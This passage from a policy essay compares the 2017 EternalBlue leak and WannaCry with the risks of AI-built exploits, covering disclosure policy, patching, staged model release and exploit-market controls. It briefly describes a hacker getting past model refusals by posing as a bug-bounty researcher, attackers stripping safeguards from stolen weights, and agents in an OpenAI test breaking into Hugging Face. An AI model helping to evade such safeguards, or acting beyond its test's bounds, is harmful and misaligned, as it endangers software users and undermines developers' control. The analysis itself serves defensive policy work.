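In the summer of 2025, the survey's respondents also forecast when AI would reach the level in the scenario. Halstead and Righetti give the median expert's forecast as 2031 in their summary but 2032 in the main text, and the median superforecaster's as 2029 in the summary but 2030 in the main text. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, three months after the last replies came in. Halstead and Righetti now say the forecasts look conservative.

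That doesn't mean the scenario is already real. Specialists with very large computing budgets produced Anthropic's results, and none of the exploits that Halstead and Righetti reviewed had all four features of an elite one. Nobody seems to have published the experiment that the scenario describes, in which several dozen ordinary professional hackers would get a model without safeguards for three months and researchers would count how many end up with an elite exploit.

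## What limited the damage in 2017, and would it work against AI-built exploits?

The NSA's warning to Microsoft probably did more to limit the damage in 2017 than any other deliberate action. Microsoft released a patch a month before the leak, and anyone who had installed it was safe from EternalBlue. WannaCry's kill switch also helped a great deal, but that was an accident. An AI-built exploit may come with no warning, since only the person who built it needs to know which flaw it uses.

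### Telling the software's maker

The warning mattered mainly because it gave people time to install the patch. Microsoft could probably have written one quickly after the leak, just as Adobe fixed the first flaw from the Hacking Team files within three days. But WannaCry broke out 28 days after the leak, so people would have had less than four weeks to install even a patch written that fast, instead of two months.

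Critics thought the NSA should have warned Microsoft years earlier. The US government decides whether to disclose a software flaw through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), in which several agencies weigh the flaw's intelligence value against the risk to everyone who uses the software. According to the *Washington Post* report reprinted in the Daily Herald, the NSA had its own internal process for many years, and in spring 2014 the Obama White House started a new one that included the FBI, the CIA and the Department of Homeland Security. Schneier's *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks* quotes some of the questions on the officials' list, such as how much risk the flaw poses if nobody patches it and how badly the government needs the intelligence.

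Halstead and Righetti describe the 2014 reform as a shift towards telling software makers about security flaws. The NSA still kept EternalBlue secret for at least two more years, until it learned of the theft. One former employee told the *Post* that the intelligence gathered with it was "unreal".

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, responded to WannaCry in *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, comparing the theft of the exploits to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. He noted that the CIA had also lost control of vulnerabilities that spring. He wanted a "Digital Geneva Convention" that would require governments to report flaws to software makers rather than stockpile, sell or exploit them. No such treaty exists. The company had an interest in drawing attention to the NSA's role because the flaw was in Microsoft's product, though Smith accepted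 that technology companies have the first responsibility.

Richard Ledgett, who had just retired as the NSA's deputy director, told the *Post* that disclosing every flaw would amount to "unilateral disarmament". Two NSA directors have said the agency reports about nine in ten of the flaws it finds. But the tenth it keeps presumably includes the most useful flaws, which are often in the most widely used software. Samir Jain, a former White House cyber official, said that wide use makes a flaw more valuable to spies but should also count heavily in favour of disclosure.

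The government published the VEP's rules on 15 November 2017, seven months after the leak. FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) reports that the rules name the agencies involved and list what they must consider. Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, said the government had given up some "really exquisite capabilities" to keep American systems secure. Outsiders can now judge the rules but can't check how officials apply them to a particular flaw.

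### Would somebody else have found the flaw?

The strongest argument for keeping flaws secret depends on how often different people find the same one. Reporting a flaw that nobody else is likely to find protects people from an attack that probably wouldn't have come, but keeping a flaw secret when others are likely to find it leaves everybody exposed to criminals and foreign spies.

In 2017 two groups of researchers tried to measure how often other people find the flaws that secret exploits rely on. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND obtained a private collection of about 200 zero-day exploits. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* reports that other people discovered fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws within 90 days and 5.7 per cent within a year, while 40 per cent became public at some point in the life of the collection. The average exploit lasted 6.9 years. On these numbers, reporting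 a flaw promptly does little good.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found a higher figure among flaws that researchers had reported to software makers. About 12.7 per cent had more than one discoverer, ranging from 10.8 per cent for Google's Chrome browser to 21.9 per cent for Android phones. They had first claimed, in Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*, that 15 to 20 per cent of flaws had a second discoverer within a year. *What You See Is What You Get* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) then acknowledged two mistakes, and the corrected version was published in October.

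The gap between the two studies is smaller than it looks from their headline figures. Ablon's slides for Black Hat's *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) note that the rediscovery rate depends heavily on the period a researcher chooses. For an agency that keeps a flaw for five years, the relevant risk is the five-year one. If RAND's 5.7 per cent applied in every year, the chance that somebody else would find the flaw within five years would be about one in four. Even on this figure, which favours the NSA, that is a substantial risk for a flaw in hundreds of millions of computers.

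Neither study could measure how often foreign intelligence services rediscover flaws, which is what the critics worry about most, because a service that finds a flaw will also keep it secret. Herr and colleagues did find that more than 60 per cent of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. But this is weak evidence that a flaw nobody reports for five years is fairly safe after the first month, because the maker usually fixes a reported flaw, and then nobody can find it again.

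More importantly, the Shadow Brokers didn't need to rediscover anything, because somebody had stolen the NSA's work. Buckeye probably copied its version from an NSA attack. An agency that keeps a flaw secret risks theft and copying as well as rediscovery, and in this case theft and copying were what mattered. I expect the combined risk to favour telling the maker about a flaw as widespread as EternalBlue's well before five years have passed, though someone who had seen the intelligence might disagree.

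AI may change the rate of rediscovery. If attackers, defenders and spies all search the same code with similar models, they may find the same flaws much more often. Halstead and Righetti think it is unclear whether the rate will rise or fall, because people use different models, instructions and supporting software. If the overlap is large, the flaws an agency keeps secret will lose their value sooner, and a defender who searches first will remove many of the flaws that attackers would have found. If it is small, Mozilla could fix hundreds of flaws in Firefox and an attacker could still find others.

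### Patches for people who don't patch

On 13 May 2017, the day after WannaCry began, Microsoft gave everyone an update for Windows XP, Windows 8 and Windows Server 2003, a step its *Customer Guidance for WannaCrypt attacks* (2017) calls "highly unusual". Until then, only customers with a special support agreement could get updates for those versions. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Addresses Nation-State Attacks in Security Release* (2017) says these agreements are fairly costly and that mostly large organisations buy them. Microsoft did the same a month later, citing a higher risk of attacks by states.

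The May update came too late for WannaCry's first victims, but it reached people before NotPetya and long before the mining gangs stopped using EternalBlue. Microsoft could release it that quickly because it already knew about the flaw. However, Microsoft can't release such updates every month, and owners who expect free updates have less reason to replace old machines.

Most of the worms' victims could have protected themselves by installing the March patch. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) gives the best explanation of why so many companies didn't. It describes them as "trailing-edge organisations", which rely on old software and have few security staff. A British government survey found that only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40 per cent used two-factor authentication, which asks for a second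 proof of identity besides a password.

Murphy and Stone argue that this neglect was partly rational. Each attack took human work, and people with the right skills could earn a good living legally, so there were far more vulnerable companies than skilled criminals to attack them. A small manufacturer could reasonably expect not to be attacked. Companies also don't pay for most of the harm to customers whose data they lose, and they tend to spend more on security only after an attack.

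This reasoning didn't hold for WannaCry because a worm spreads indiscriminately. Murphy and Stone expect AI to undermine it more permanently, by making each additional attack cheap and shortening the time between a patch and an exploit. If they're right, a slow company that caught up with today's best defenders would still be too slow. The later ARTEX attacks fit their prediction about cheap attacks fairly well, since the attackers used cheap models to target neglected systems.

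Some people patch quickly. In 2021, when attackers were exploiting flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email servers, owners patched 80 per cent of the servers within ten days and more than 92 per cent within 23. Halstead and Righetti think the attacks probably made these owners patch faster than usual. A Microsoft document from 2020 suggests that Windows 10 users install 90 per cent of patches within a week.

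Patching at those speeds would have stopped most of WannaCry, which came 59 days after the patch. It would do less against somebody who can turn a patch into an exploit in a day. If a flaw affected 400 million machines, as the one EternalBlue exploited did by one estimate, and owners patched 90 per cent of them within a week, 40 million would still be vulnerable, about 170 times as many as WannaCry infected. Many of them would be behind firewalls, but a worm wouldn't need to reach them all to spread further than WannaCry did.

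Some defences work even against flaws that defenders don't know about. Windows stopped including the old file-sharing protocol by default in 2017, and newer systems usually don't accept file-sharing requests from the open internet. An attacker who found another flaw in the old protocol today would reach far fewer machines, with or without help from an AI model. Some old equipment may still depend on the protocol, but I think this kind of defence carries over to AI-built exploits better than anything else defenders did after 2017.

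### Keeping the tool away from attackers

The NSA's secrecy kept EternalBlue away from criminals for about five years before the exploit leaked. AI companies now restrict their strongest models in a similar way, but they can hardly expect those restrictions to last as long.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both used *staged release*, in which a company gives a model to trusted users first and to others later or with more safeguards. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to roughly 150 organisations it had vetted, through Project Glasswing. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, under which its models refuse fewer requests from people who prove their identity and defensive purpose. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it limited the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios.

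Staged release has one big advantage over the NSA's secrecy. An NSA operator needed a copy of EternalBlue to use it, so anyone with access could take the tool. A Glasswing partner sends requests to Anthropic's model and receives answers, so a careless employee can expose an account but not the model. However, 150 organisations have many employees and contractors, and Anthropic can't supervise them as the NSA could supervise its own staff.

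The restrictions have partly held. No one is publicly known to have stolen the files of either company's best model. But if the headline about unauthorised users reaching Mythos through a contractor is true, the limits on who can use it have failed at least once. It's not clear what those users did with the model. If they had it write an exploit, they would still have the exploit after their accounts were closed.

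A second weakness of limiting who can buy a model is that it doesn't prevent the developer from losing control of it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were part of an OpenAI test. The NSA had no equivalent problem with EternalBlue, which did nothing until an operator launched it.

Governments can also get a hosted model withdrawn. In June 2026, Anthropic publicly released Fable, a version of Mythos with strong safeguards. Halstead and Righetti report that Anthropic suspended it for all users after an American export-control directive. 9to5Mac reported that a newer version, Fable 5.1, came out in September.

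But staged release doesn't stop another company from publishing an equally good model. Open models are four to seven months behind on many hacking tests, so the restriction on a given level of ability would last about a tenth as long as the NSA's secrecy did. It might last longer for writing exploits, where Kimi K3 was still far behind. Either way, staged release only delays the spread of the ability, and its value depends on what defenders do in that time.

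### Is four months enough?

Halstead and Righetti asked their experts and superforecasters how much two policies would reduce the risk of a worm that does more than $10 billion of damage. They assumed that AI already let a quarter of moderately skilled individual hackers build elite exploits, and compared each policy with publishing the model without safeguards.

Under the first policy, the company keeps the model on its own computers, trains it to refuse requests for exploits and protects its weights well enough to stop a moderately determined hacker. Under the second, it gives the public that restricted version and gives a few defenders one that refuses nothing. The defenders are four software companies (Microsoft, Meta, Apple and Google) and three carefully vetted groups of freelance researchers who hunt for flaws. After four months, the company publishes the unrestricted model.

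The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought either policy would reduce the risk. Respondents disagreed widely about how much, and some expected only a small effect.

Respondents thought refusals would mostly stop hobbyists and individual hackers. More capable attackers could get around the safeguards, or steal the weights, remove the refusals and sell exploits as a service. Respondents also pointed out that a company can look for suspicious patterns among its users but will struggle to tell a criminal from a legitimate researcher, since both ask for the same things. The hacker in the Mexican case took advantage of this by claiming to work for a bug bounty programme.

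Several respondents thought four months of early access was too short because defenders have so much software to protect and may find more flaws than they can fix, without knowing which are most urgent. Others argued that publishing the model afterwards cancels most of the benefit, since attackers can keep using it for years.

Four months is longer than the 31 days between the patch and the leak in 2017, or the 59 between the patch and WannaCry, but defenders would have more to do in that time. In March 2017 Microsoft already knew about the flaw and had written the patch, so people only had to install it. In the survey's scenario, defenders start with a model and an unknown number of flaws. If owners take between two weeks and three months to install 90 per cent of patches, as Halstead and Righetti think plausible, defenders have between one and three and a half months to find the flaws and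 write all the patches. At the pace of 2008 to 2014, when it took about 100 days for half of users to install a patch, they would have about three weeks.

I share the respondents' doubts about how much a four-month head start would help the whole economy, but it could make a large difference to a few products. Apple, Google and Microsoft can find flaws, fix them and send out updates themselves. The definition of an elite exploit covers only software on more than 10 million systems, and a modest number of companies make most of that software. A head start would help these companies most, and the survey's scenario includes several of them. Hospitals with old equipment would gain much less.

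Project Glasswing is a real version of the second policy, with about 150 organisations instead of seven. It has no preset length, and open models may take longer than four months to catch up. The respondents answered in the summer of 2025, before the project existed, so their estimates don't reflect how quickly defenders found flaws with Mythos Preview. Mozilla's 271 fixes suggest that finding flaws was less of an obstacle than many people had assumed. Getting slow organisations to install the fixes is probably still harder.

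Halstead and Righetti also mention that companies could combine early access with larger rewards for people who find flaws. Apple, Google and Microsoft each pay on the order of tens of millions of dollars in rewards. If AI-enabled worms would cost the world billions a year, paying several times as much would be cheap, though it would not help get patches installed.

### Policing the market

Controls on the trade in exploits did not limit the damage in 2017, because the Shadow Brokers failed to sell their tools and then gave them away. Such controls matter more for cases like Coruna, which probably passed from buyer to buyer, and Trenchant, where an insider sold to a broker.

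Britain and France started the main international effort, the Pall Mall Process, in February 2024. Governments, companies and researchers use it to discuss the market in commercial hacking tools, including spyware and exploits. In April 2025 more than 20 states backed its voluntary code of practice, which asks them to supervise their own use of such tools and discourage irresponsible sellers, for example through export controls. Russia and China did not join, so the code offers little protection against a Russian broker that says it sells to Russian customers.

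Governments can punish such a broker more directly. The United States imposed sanctions on Operation Zero in February 2026, the same month a court sentenced Peter Williams. Sanctions can make it harder for a broker to pay Western sellers, and Williams's prison term may deter other insiders. But people who secretly sell to brokers already take precautions, and it's too early to say whether either measure has reduced the trade.

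These controls are based on the assumption that few people can make good exploits. A government can watch a handful of companies and perhaps a few hundred skilled researchers. If AI let thousands of hackers build their own exploits, many would never deal with a broker because they would have no need to buy them. The controls would still apply to anybody who sold exploits as a service, a danger the survey's respondents raised.

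### When nobody knows what the attacker has

The NSA could warn Microsoft because it found out about the theft and knew which flaws its own tools used. When a hacker builds an exploit with AI, there is no previous owner who could notice a theft and warn the vendor. The measures that limited the damage in 2017 differ a good deal in how much they depend on such a warning.

| Measure | What somebody must know first | If an AI-built exploit gives no notice |
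|---|---|---|
| Warning the maker | The particular flaw | Impossible, unless a defender happens to find the same flaw |
| Ordinary and emergency patches | The particular flaw | Useless until somebody finds the flaw or catches an attack |
| Trade controls | Who is selling | Little use against hackers who build their own |
| Staged release | That a model is dangerous | Still works until an equally good model is open |
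| Early access for defenders | That a model is dangerous | Still works for flaws that defenders find and fix first |
| Switching off unneeded features | Nothing about the flaw | Still works |

Staged release and early access require a company to recognise, before it releases a model, that the model can build dangerous exploits. Finding out after the weights are public is too late. Halstead and Righetti therefore want AI companies to test specifically for elite exploits.

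Hosted models might also give software makers some of the warning they would otherwise lack. If an attacker builds an exploit with a model that runs on a company's computers, the company could in principle recognise the exploit in its records and tell the software's maker, which would be the closest equivalent to the NSA's call to Microsoft. But the company would have to spot the exploit among many legitimate requests, and in the Mexican case Anthropic acted only after an outside firm had reported the theft. If the attacker runs an open model on his own machine, no company has records to check.

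Without advance warning, a software maker would first learn of a flaw from an attack. A fast-spreading worm would be noticed quickly, and researchers would have a copy within hours, as they did with WannaCry. The maker could then write a patch, perhaps with AI's help, and protect everyone the worm hadn't yet reached. But a hacker who used the same exploit on a few carefully chosen victims might go unnoticed for years, during which the maker wouldn't know there was a flaw to fix.
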